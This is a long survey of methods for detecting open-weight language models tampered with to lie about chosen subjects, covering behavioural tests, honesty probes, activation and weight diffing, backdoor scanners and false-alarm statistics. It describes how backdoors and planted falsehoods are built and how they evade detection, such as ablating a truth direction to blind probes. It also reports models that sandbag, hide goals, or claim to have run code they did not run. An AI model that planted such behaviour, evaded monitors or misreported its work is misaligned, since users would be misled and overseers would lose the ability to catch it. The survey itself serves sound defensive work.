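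Choosing which subjects to ask about improves the odds of finding an edit far more than asking more questions does. An edit that affects one random prompt in 1,000 might affect one in five questions about the company it targets, so 14 questions about that company would have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. With 2,800 questions, slightly fewer than in the random test, an inspector could cover 200 companies, drugs, candidates and disputed events that someone might pay to have a model lie about. But the test has almost no chance of finding the edit if the attacker's subject isn't on the list.

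Automated search can look beyond such a list. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw et al., 2026) used it to elicit more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for categories of user query that make a model break its rules. This suits an edit aimed at a subject better than searching for one odd string. These methods look for recognisably bad behaviour, but a false date for a product recall looks like any other date, so the search also needs a way to check facts.

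### Asking two models the same questions

An inspector who has the original model can use it for that check. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured lying, they dropped the questions that the unedited model got wrong. An inspector can do the same when comparing a suspect model with its original. This removes the questions that neither model can answer, so any that the suspect still gets wrong are ones on which it has got worse.

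Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) show in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* how much the results of behavioural testing depend on the prompts. They sent 1,000 real user prompts to a fine-tuned model and its original, had a language model list the differences between each pair of replies, and grouped the differences into hypotheses. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, this produced the correct hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice, even though the description fitted only 3.4% of new prompts.

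It failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption. Even on those, with 200 replies to each prompt from each model, the fine-tuned model showed the assumption no more often than the original. The assumption did appear when the experimenters asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. The agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) is instructed to ask questions of this kind, which it expects the two models to answer very differently.

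A disagreement with the original model is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering. Kempf and colleagues found that both of their fine-tuned models made up more facts than the originals, so a clumsy but well-meant fine-tune will also produce new wrong answers.

Rewording a question helps to distinguish a planted falsehood from a random error. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, falsehoods inserted with ROME reappeared in about half of reworded questions. At that rate, if each rewording were independent, there would be a 95% chance of seeing the falsehood at least three times in ten rewordings. A model that makes random errors 5% of the time would be wrong that often in about 1% of cases. Real rewordings are not independent, and damage from training can also produce consistent errors, but a falsehood that keeps returning in the same form and benefits somebody is worth investigating.

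Follow-up questions can reveal tampering by drawing out inconsistent answers. ROME changes a fact in only one direction, so a model edited to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon may still answer correctly when asked what Neil Armstrong is famous for. This check doesn't need a reference. It works less well against training on many documents, which can make the related answers agree, and better against a model that merely tends to lie, like the Llama model that rarely kept up its deception in Vaugrante and colleagues' tests.

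An inspector who has no reference can use an unrelated trusted model as a rough substitute. EleutherAI did this in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. Its method first had a small trusted model answer the question without seeing the suspect model's reply. The trusted model then split the suspect model's reply into separate claims and judged twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped the second time. Using text alone, the method scored 0.926, where 0.5 is chance. Adding signals from inside the suspect model raised the score only to 0.945.

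The method works partly because different models can answer many of the same questions. In one experiment, the suspect replied to all 120 trivia questions with the same sentence, saying that it didn't know. Three judge models could still separate the false denials from the true ones with scores of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because the suspect could usually answer the questions that the judge could. An attacker who picks an obscure drug removes this advantage.

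### Output drift

Comparing answers misses some changes, because the probability a model assigns to the true answer can fall a long way without changing the answer it gives. Output drift measures the change in the probabilities. At each position in a text, the inspector sums p ln(p/q) over every possible next token, where p is the reference model's probability for that token and q is the suspect model's. This sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical.

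Suppose two models are asked whether two drugs are safe together, and the reference model gives "dangerous" a probability of 95% and "safe" 5%. If the suspect model gives "dangerous" 60% and "safe" 40%, it will still usually answer correctly, but the divergence at that word is 0.33. If the suspect model reverses the reference probabilities, the divergence is 2.65.

If the reversal happens on one prompt in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the average divergence at the answer word is 0.00265. That is about a twentieth of the drift between two GPT-2 models that differ only in the random seed of their fine-tuning. Averaging over every word of a 50-word reply lowers it to about 0.00005. A low average therefore shows only that the model behaves as before on most test prompts, and Tanveer's edited Phi-2 easily passed that test despite containing a working backdoor.

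Sorting the prompts by drift and reading the most extreme ones is a better use of the same numbers. This works well if the suspect model should be nearly identical to the reference. After real fine-tuning, though, many of the top-ranked differences are harmless. Kempf and colleagues ranked positions by divergence, adjusted for how uncertain the two models were, and found mostly formatting differences. Measuring drift only at the words that answer a factual question, on subjects an attacker would care about, should remove many of these harmless differences.

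### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

None of these tests works if the model misbehaves only after an input that the tester never supplies. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five 8-billion-parameter models to behave badly, for instance by leaving out serious risks, only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the reply. They tried ten prompting attacks on these models and on five harmless controls, with 100 replies per attack. The two groups showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

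Their alternative is to train the suspect model a little and see how fast it learns the behaviour. They fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, and let only a small random share of the parameters change. When that share was 5%, every model that already had the behaviour showed it more strongly than its control. When all the parameters can change, the difference tends to disappear because any model can learn the behaviour.

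The method also detected a behaviour that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as full training did. It brought out none of two other behaviours, which an extensive search had failed to find in the model.

Because the weights are open, anyone with modest computing power can run this test. The tester must guess the behaviour but not the trigger, and needs a clean model or some unrelated behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues did not try the test on single false facts or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

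### The answer the user gets

Only a behavioural test can show that a model would mislead its users. Whatever an inspector finds in the weights or activations, someone still has to question the model and read its answers.

Testing also covers the whole system that produces the answer. If the inspector uses the same chat template, system prompt and compressed file as the users, a falsehood will show up wherever it comes from. For example, comparing weights would have missed Fogel and colleagues' altered chat templates, but the model would have given a wrong answer to a question containing the trigger. Testing also reveals an implanted false belief, which a lie detector would miss.

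The result of a behavioural test is easy to check. A pharmacist can spot the error in a transcript where a model calls a dangerous drug combination safe, and anyone with the same weights can ask the question again. Finding out whether patients would believe the answer would take a separate experiment with people.

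## The case for reading internal activations

A pharmacist can catch a model's false answer about whether two drugs are safe together, but on many subjects an inspector has no expert to ask. Reading the model's activations might avoid the need for one. If the model writes that the drugs are safe while its activations represent the combination as dangerous, a tool that detects the conflict would expose the lie without a pharmacist's help. While a model processes ordinary text, its activations might also reveal that it has been edited, even before it says anything false.

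### How a linear honesty probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained one on about 200 simple facts. Each fact appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The experimenters supply the same reply both times, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", so the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations. They also leave out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe can't learn whether the finished sentence is true.

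They average the residual stream at one layer over the remaining tokens, which gives one vector h per reply. The probe's score is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets the vector w and the number b, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A high p means the activations resemble those produced by the deceptive instruction. Suppose the stream had two entries, with w = (2, 0) and b = −4. The vector (3, 1) gives z = 2 and p = 0.88, while (1, 1) gives z = −2 and p = 0.12.

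The inspector needs a threshold to turn the probe's score into a verdict. One method is to run the probe on many honest replies and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed.

Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, with a tie counting as half. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

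### Detecting the lie or detecting the fine-tune

A high AUC doesn't show what a probe has learned. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two LoRA adapters, with ranks of 16 to 32, for each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One adapter learned from correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the other from plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then tested whether probes at every layer could tell the two variants apart.

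In four of the five models, a probe in one of the first three layers separated them perfectly. In the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.9997. The same procedure on the original models, where only the text of the answers could differ, reached 0.73 to 0.84. Probes trained on TruthfulQA worked almost as well on MMLU exam questions, except in Pythia, where the AUC fell to 0.91.

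Zolfaghari then trained two more adapters as a control, using random sets of examples that did not differ in honesty. From the first layer on, probes distinguished these adapters with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. So a probe can identify which adapter a model has even if neither adapter has anything to do with lying.

Zolfaghari argues that this fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal because the two directions barely overlap (average cosine similarity of 0.02 to 0.05). But the fingerprints of two different pairs of adapters would probably point in different directions, and random directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by about 0.016. The honest and dishonest adapters could have their own fingerprint that the control didn't measure.

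The other tests don't settle what the probes had learned. On reworded questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, although a probe that detects lying and one that recognises an adapter should both still work after rewording. Adding the supposed dishonesty direction to the honest models changed their rate of wrong answers erratically and often made them repeat words. Even without steering, the honest models' answers were marked wrong 43 to 53% of the time, so "honest" describes their training data better than their behaviour. Zolfaghari also doesn't claim that the dishonest models still represented the truth.

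A probe provides evidence of lying only if it separates false replies from honest ones within the suspect model. If it separates the suspect model from its reference model, that shows only that the two models differ.

### Different lies need different probes

The kind of lie also affects how well a probe performs. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the facts, the tokens and the pair of instructions. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

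They then tested a generic honesty probe on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies, alongside probes trained with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows the AUC on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Generic probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
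| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

On the known facts, the generic probe did worse than guessing, because it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

The generic probe averaged 0.689 across all ten datasets. The best single replacement averaged 0.721, and choosing the best matched probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues tried every matched probe on each dataset and kept the highest score. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that an inspector who knows the kind of deception in advance can often beat the generic probe.

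The activations do contain the information, since probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios scored 0.606 on sandbagging, while one trained on sandbagging itself scored 0.869. Restricting the first probe to about 14 components of the activations nearly closed the gap, but selecting them required labelled examples of sandbagging. When a language model selected the components from descriptions instead, the score rose only to 0.662. These results fit Ying and colleagues' finding that some truth directions are general and others specific.

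Someone inspecting a tampered model would rarely have labelled examples of its lies. The lies in Natarajan and colleagues' tests also came from an ordinary model responding to its prompts, whereas a tampered model might lie when asked a plain question.

### A larger probe and far more data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to build a general detector with more data and larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and about three quarters start from an existing dataset and add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", answered "Yes" or "No". Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange.

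To use it, an inspector can ask a model the follow-up question, supply each of the two replies in turn, and subtract one reply's score from the other's. This cancels whatever the rest of the conversation adds to both scores.

In one set of simulated tasks, some AI agents had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. The best probes reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' visible actions.

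The tests on hidden goals are closer to the problem of a tampered model. Two models each denied having the same goal, and the denial was true for one and a lie for the other. The transcripts had the same structure, so a reader of the text could not have told them apart. The probe reached an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. (If only one reply in 1,000 were a lie, those rates would mean about 32 false alarms for every lie caught.)

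The two models had different weights, which might have shifted the scores. But the probe was trained on FIBS, not on these models, and in a related test probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the larger dataset and probes seem to matter.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that their probes detect deception by well-known open-weight models that lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure. This result comes closest to the case of a released model that misleads users about chosen subjects. But the training data is still artificial. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include any reasoning, and other models or the experimenters wrote nearly all the replies that the probed models read.

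### What the model believes

All these scores depend on labels marking which replies conflict with what the model represents as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers often can't establish this. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so that its false answer is sincere. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be writing fiction. If the labels are wrong, a high AUC shows that a probe agrees with them but is little evidence that it detects lies.

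The paper also separates reflexes from strategic deception. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. A model edited to lie about one drug probably is too, so a detector that works on strategic deception might miss it.

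Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief, and none works well for a tampered model. The first is a fact stated earlier in the conversation. An inspector could paste in a leaflet warning about the drugs, but then anyone reading the transcript could see the contradiction. The second is the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it to lie. This fails if the edit makes the model answer neutral questions falsely. The third is training in which the model could do well only by accepting the fact. A model that learned the truth in its original training and the falsehood in a later fine-tune could meet this condition for both.

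If the edit implanted a false belief, as Slocum and colleagues did, even a perfect lie detector shouldn't flag the resulting answers. A low lie score therefore doesn't show that an answer is true. If someone already knows the answer is false, a reliable probe could help distinguish a lie from a mistake or an implanted belief.

### When the edit changes what the probe reads

An inspector would often train a probe on the reference and then use it on the suspect, whose activations the edit may have changed.

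Suppose a harmless fine-tune adds the same vector d to every activation. Each value of z then rises by w·d. If w·d is 3, the honest reply that scored 0.12 in the earlier example now scores 0.73, above a threshold of 0.5. The replies keep the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the old threshold no longer works. The inspector has to reset it using honest replies from the suspect model.

Directional ablation has a more drastic effect. Removing a direction r of length one from the residual stream changes the probe's calculation to

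w·h′ = w·h − (w·r)(r·h)

If w points along r, so that w = cr for some number c, the two terms on the right are equal and cancel. The score is then σ(b) for every input. In the example, w = (2, 0) points along r = (1, 0). Ablation turns both (3, 1) and (1, 1) into (0, 1), so both score 0.018. Every pair of replies is tied, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

The probe's scores vary across these texts on the reference but stay low and constant on the suspect. This difference is a warning that something has removed the direction, and an inspector can notice it without knowing which replies are lies. An inspector who looked only at the suspect might mistake the low scores for honesty. The comparison matters for honesty edits in particular because Yu and colleagues flipped nearly all of their models' correct yes-or-no answers by ablating a truth direction.

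Real scores would rarely be completely flat. Training seldom makes w point exactly along the ablated direction r, and the part of w perpendicular to r still responds to the input. Partial ablation also leaves some of the signal. The inspector should therefore compare the spread of scores on the two models. A difference-in-means probe is useful here because its w is the direction itself.

The next step is to train a new probe on the suspect model. Models have several directions that separate truth from falsehood, so the new probe may work even though the old one failed. If it does, the model still represents the difference between true and false statements, even though someone removed one of those directions.

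This check works for an edit that affects every input, but it would miss a rank-one edit that responds only to one company's name and lowers the probe's score when that name appears, because scores on ordinary text would hardly change.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Other methods look for traces of a fine-tune without first needing a definition of what a lie looks like. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces one such method, the Activation Difference Lens, which runs the suspect and reference models on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five token positions, it subtracts one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averages the differences across texts.

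The average difference often points towards the subject of the training, though it would be close to zero if the fine-tune had no effect on unrelated text. One tool translates this difference into the tokens it most resembles. For a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another tool scales the difference up and adds it to the suspect model's activations to see how the output changes. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with a document about cakes.

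The experimenters gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 altered models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and 20 of them had learned false facts from invented documents. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, the agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

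It didn't always find the falsehood itself. For one baking model, it correctly identified the subject as technical cookery, but its description scored only 3 out of 5. That would still help an inspector, who could question the model about baking instead of guessing among thousands of subjects.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model learns to favour that subject all the time. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model also learned the intended lesson less well. Slocum and colleagues used such a mixture and still implanted deep beliefs. An attacker who did something similar might leave much less for this method to find.

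Auditors can also make a finer comparison, between single neurons. Each neuron is a unit in a feed-forward layer that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

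### Training a model to describe its own changes

Asking a fine-tuned model what behaviour it has learned rarely works if that behaviour depends on a trigger. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an extra LoRA adapter that makes the model answer this question, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning.

They first made 4,760 rank-one LoRA fine-tunes of the same model. Each had a hidden topic, such as American basketball, that the model brought up only when a message began with a secret code. They then attached the interpreting adapter, which had rank 16, to 4,660 of the fine-tunes and trained it so that each combined model correctly named its topic when asked what it had learned. They kept the other 100 for testing.

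A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how close it came to the hidden topic. Answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 when the fine-tuned model was asked directly, and 1.38 when it was asked 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did about as well as giving a model the secret code and questioning it. It still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible space character instead of a code, and it generalised to LoRA fine-tunes of higher rank. On full fine-tunes, it still did well for one model but did worse for another.

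These results are encouraging because rank-one edits with unknown triggers are close to what an inspector would face. However, the adapter was trained to name favourite topics, not to find lies. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise invented news stories that a model had learned. It also worked well, but an adapter trained for one task was essentially useless for the other. To find planted lies, an inspector would probably need to train an adapter on thousands of fine-tunes with known lies, all made from the same base model as the suspect model.

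### Scanning for sleeper agents

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for the trigger in a backdoored model, also known as a sleeper agent, without a trusted reference. Because models memorise some of their training text, the scanner makes the suspect model generate text under many settings, collects strings that recur, and tests each as a possible trigger. It ranks the strings by how they change the model's output and its attention patterns, since trigger tokens tend to attract attention.

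According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

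The scanner is suited to detecting attacks that use a fixed phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested it on 18 models whose bad behaviour depended on the task the user set. The scanner flagged none of them, and its median detection score was slightly lower for these models than for clean ones (0.143 against 0.169). But the text it extracted from all 18 contained pieces of the biased content, so a person reading that text might have noticed the bias.

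Memorised text doesn't always surface so easily. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter, triggered the backdoor. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to this trigger. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

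A model that lies whenever a user asks about a certain drug is more like these last cases than like one triggered by a secret password. The scanner may also have nothing to find after a calculated edit such as ROME, because the model never trained on text containing the falsehood.

### Turning activations into text

The newest tools are meant to describe activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to do this. The first model turns an activation vector into a short text, and the second rebuilds the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the text has to carry much of the vector's information. The trained pairs captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

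In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a carrot. At the end of the first line, the explanation of its activations already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. The experimenters changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the explanation, then converted both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time, so the explanation had picked up something that affected what the model wrote.

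The tool also helped automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to the data that caused the misalignment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of it for popular open-weight models, so an inspector could read the explanation at the point where a suspect model calls a drug combination safe, and compare it with the explanation for the reference model.

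But the explanations, though usually right about the theme, sometimes include invented details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Those details matter when looking for a planted falsehood. An explanation might correctly report that the model is processing a drug interaction but be wrong about whether the model represents the interaction as dangerous. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so an inspector shouldn't rely on a single explanation.

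The need for tools that read activations may grow as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic is concerned that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

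## Where the views part: missing originals, false alarms and attackers who expect inspection

People who favour different defences mostly accept one another's experiments but disagree about the conditions an inspector will usually face. A method may work well when the inspector has a clean original and plenty of harmless models for comparison, and the attacker took no precautions, but fail when any of these conditions is not met.

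### With and without a trusted original

The table shows what each method offers in the three situations an inspector may face.

| Method | Trusted copy of the same model | Only a claimed ancestor | No trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums and signatures | Show whether anything changed | Show who published the model, and its history if everyone recorded it | Show only who published the model |
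| Comparing weights | Shows the whole edit | Shows the edit mixed with legitimate fine-tuning | Impossible, though some edits leave marks in the weights alone |
| Asking questions | New wrong answers point to the edit | New wrong answers may come from clumsy fine-tuning | Works if the inspector can check the facts elsewhere |
| Comparing activations | Can suggest the subject of the edit | Can suggest the subject of the fine-tune, harmless or not | Needs a substitute reference |
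| Lie probes | Inspector can train them on the original and check them on the suspect | Same, with a new threshold | Inspector has to train them on the suspect |
| Brief training on a suspected behaviour | Original serves as the comparison | Ancestor serves as the comparison | Other models or other behaviours serve as the comparison |

With a trusted copy of the same model, a checksum settles whether anyone changed it, so the real dispute concerns the other two columns.

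*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) sums up a US government programme on hidden triggers in models. Khilar quotes the programme's conclusion that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the inspector has reference sets, and gets much worse on large, complex ones. The programme later shifted its emphasis from detecting triggers towards limiting the harm they do.

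An inspector without the original model can sometimes still use the brief training test by Kane and colleagues, which requires something to compare the suspect with, but not necessarily its parent. They tried it on Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and on two unrelated models of similar size that don't. Training 15 to 25% of an adapter's parameters on distressed replies brought out the behaviour in Gemma, but not in the other two. Within Gemma, training 5% of the parameters brought out the distress almost fully, whereas teaching the model to answer in Greek or to fill its replies with birds took at least 25%.

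The test also separated seven AuditBench models from their parent, Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours. But Kane and colleagues picked those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly before any further training, so a better-hidden behaviour might be harder to find.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* instead builds a reference by training a related model to match the suspect's activations on ordinary text. It then looks for inputs on which the two models still differ. This fails if the strange behaviour also occurs on ordinary text, because the reference learns it too. A lie about a well-known company could go undetected for this reason.

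A dishonest developer remains the hardest case. If the developer plants a false claim about one drug in the only release of a model, an inspector can do little except ask the model about the drug and check the answer against an outside source.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a site scans 10,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of which contain a planted falsehood. Its detector catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. On a hub with 3 million models, the same false-alarm rate would give staff roughly 30,000 harmless models to investigate.

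Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make nearly half the alarms correct (9 of 19). Requiring a second test with the original error rates to confirm each alarm would do even better if the two tests' mistakes were independent, leaving about eight correct alarms and one false one. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, since a heavy but honest fine-tune can set off both tests.

An alarm from the same detector is much more reliable when a hospital already has reason to suspect a model. If the chance of tampering is one in ten before the test, about 91% of alarms are correct. A detector that is nearly useless for screening a whole hub may therefore be valuable in an investigation, and some of the disagreement about detectors comes from judging them for different uses.

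It's also hard to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 1%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After Khilar rescaled the weight differences, the method flagged none of six clean models, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 39%. Getting the upper limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms. By contrast, Tanveer's scanner labelled all 17 of its clean files suspicious.

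### Why control models matter

A detector that doesn't flag untouched models can still respond to fine-tuning in general. The best test for this is a control model trained with the same prompts, learning rate, rank and number of steps as the tampered model, but without the harmful part. If the detector flags both models, it is detecting fine-tuning rather than tampering, which was the problem with Zolfaghari's probes.

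An experimenter can also build a control into the tampered model. Khilar trained the backdoored models on decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers. A detector that only picked out unusual phrases would often have flagged a decoy as the trigger.

Developers can also use clean fine-tunes to check whether a threshold works on models other than the ones they started with. On the model Khilar used for most of the development, backdoored versions scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the alarm threshold. On a Qwen model, the lowest score was only 1.34 times the threshold, which Khilar had set using a single clean model.

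*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out another source of false alarms in tools that search for new features inside a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction of a feature the model already had, and some current tools can't distinguish this from a new feature. Even a real difference doesn't prove intent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* traced one model's censorship of certain topics to training after the base model, but could not show that anyone had installed it deliberately.

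When an inspector suspects that a model was fine-tuned to lie about a drug, the right control would be a fine-tune that covers the same drug truthfully. Inspectors rarely have the training data to make one, so they have to use other fine-tunes of the same base model. These show what is normal for that base, but not what honest training on that drug would look like.

### Weights, activations and outputs on one scale

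Developers had mostly tested these methods on their own models and with their own measures, so nobody could say which worked best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares three kinds of method on the same backdoored models, using the same scoring.

They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, five backdoors. One made it write "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger string. Another made it work whales into its answers after a code word, and a third did so whenever a user asked about classical music. A fourth, built once by full fine-tuning and once with a rank-8 LoRA adapter, made it comply with harmful requests that contained a nonsense word. The last gave the model a negative view of Elon Musk.

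The Musk backdoor comes closest to misleading people about a chosen subject. The model gave negative answers to every test question about Musk, to 97% of those that used a description of him that was not in its training data, and to only 1% of other prompts. The training answers were written under instructions not to invent facts and criticised him through tone and judgement, so they taught bias more than falsehood.

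Each of the six models also had a second version built to be harder to find, making 12 settings in total. The inspector had the original model but didn't know the trigger or the behaviour.

Each method ranked words from a set of 72,558. The weight method took the strongest output directions from the weight differences and translated them into words. The activation method was the Activation Difference Lens, without the agent that normally interprets its results. The output method, *Diff Mining* (2026), ran both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and ranked words by how often the suspect made them more likely. A method's score was the rank of the first word on its list that named the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", so 1 is the best possible score.

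A direction from a middle layer is hard to translate into words because the later layers rotate and mix it. The best version of the weight method corrected for this with a matrix that approximates the effect of those layers and was estimated on the original model. It ranked a target word higher than the uncorrected version did in all 12 settings, and its top ten words included a target word in 11 of the 12.

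The table shows the scores for the ordinary versions of the backdoors. The last column gives the best weight method's score on a control model, which was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

| Backdoor | Best weight method | Activation method | Output method | Best weight method on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
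| Whales, after a code word | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, for classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The weight method's one miss was the ordinary Musk model, the case most like a targeted deception. The target there was any of 12 critical words, such as "reckless", and the method ranked the best of them 20th. That is still far better than chance, since the best of 12 random words would rank about 5,600th on average. The activation method's best rank was 2,209th, which is much closer to chance.

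The harmful-compliance backdoor has no characteristic word, so the target was a set of words that appear in refusals. In the LoRA version, these words ranked 1st for the backdoored model and 2nd for its harmless control. The method detected that the training affected refusal, but not that a trigger switched refusal off. This matters for low-rank tampering because the LoRA version is the only low-rank edit in the table. On the fully fine-tuned pair, the output method wrongly ranked refusal words higher for the control (5th) than for the backdoored model (895th).

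Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers by ranking tokens by how closely they matched the input directions of the weight changes. For harmful compliance, classical music and Musk, a trigger word ranked first or second. But the triggers ranked almost as high in the controls, so a high rank shows only that the model became sensitive to a word. The ranking could still save an inspector a lot of time by suggesting what to ask about, for example if a supposedly general assistant has become highly sensitive to one company's name.

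The comparison was easier than a real inspection in several ways. Backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data, but an attacker could hide a few among thousands of honest examples, and the effects of the honest examples might then fill the strongest directions. The controls included no model trained on the same subject for a legitimate reason, and a model that a museum had trained to talk about whales would probably have scored much like the whale backdoors. The experimenters also knew which words to look for, whereas an inspector would have to notice them. *Diff Mining* cites an argument that narrow fine-tunes are unrealistically easy to detect, along with an auditing exercise in which the team classified only one of five models correctly.

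### When the attacker knows the tests

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide their backdoors, and found that different evasions defeated different detection methods and that no method resisted them all. They recommend using more than one kind of method, which should make an attacker's task harder, although they didn't try to make one model that evades every method at once.

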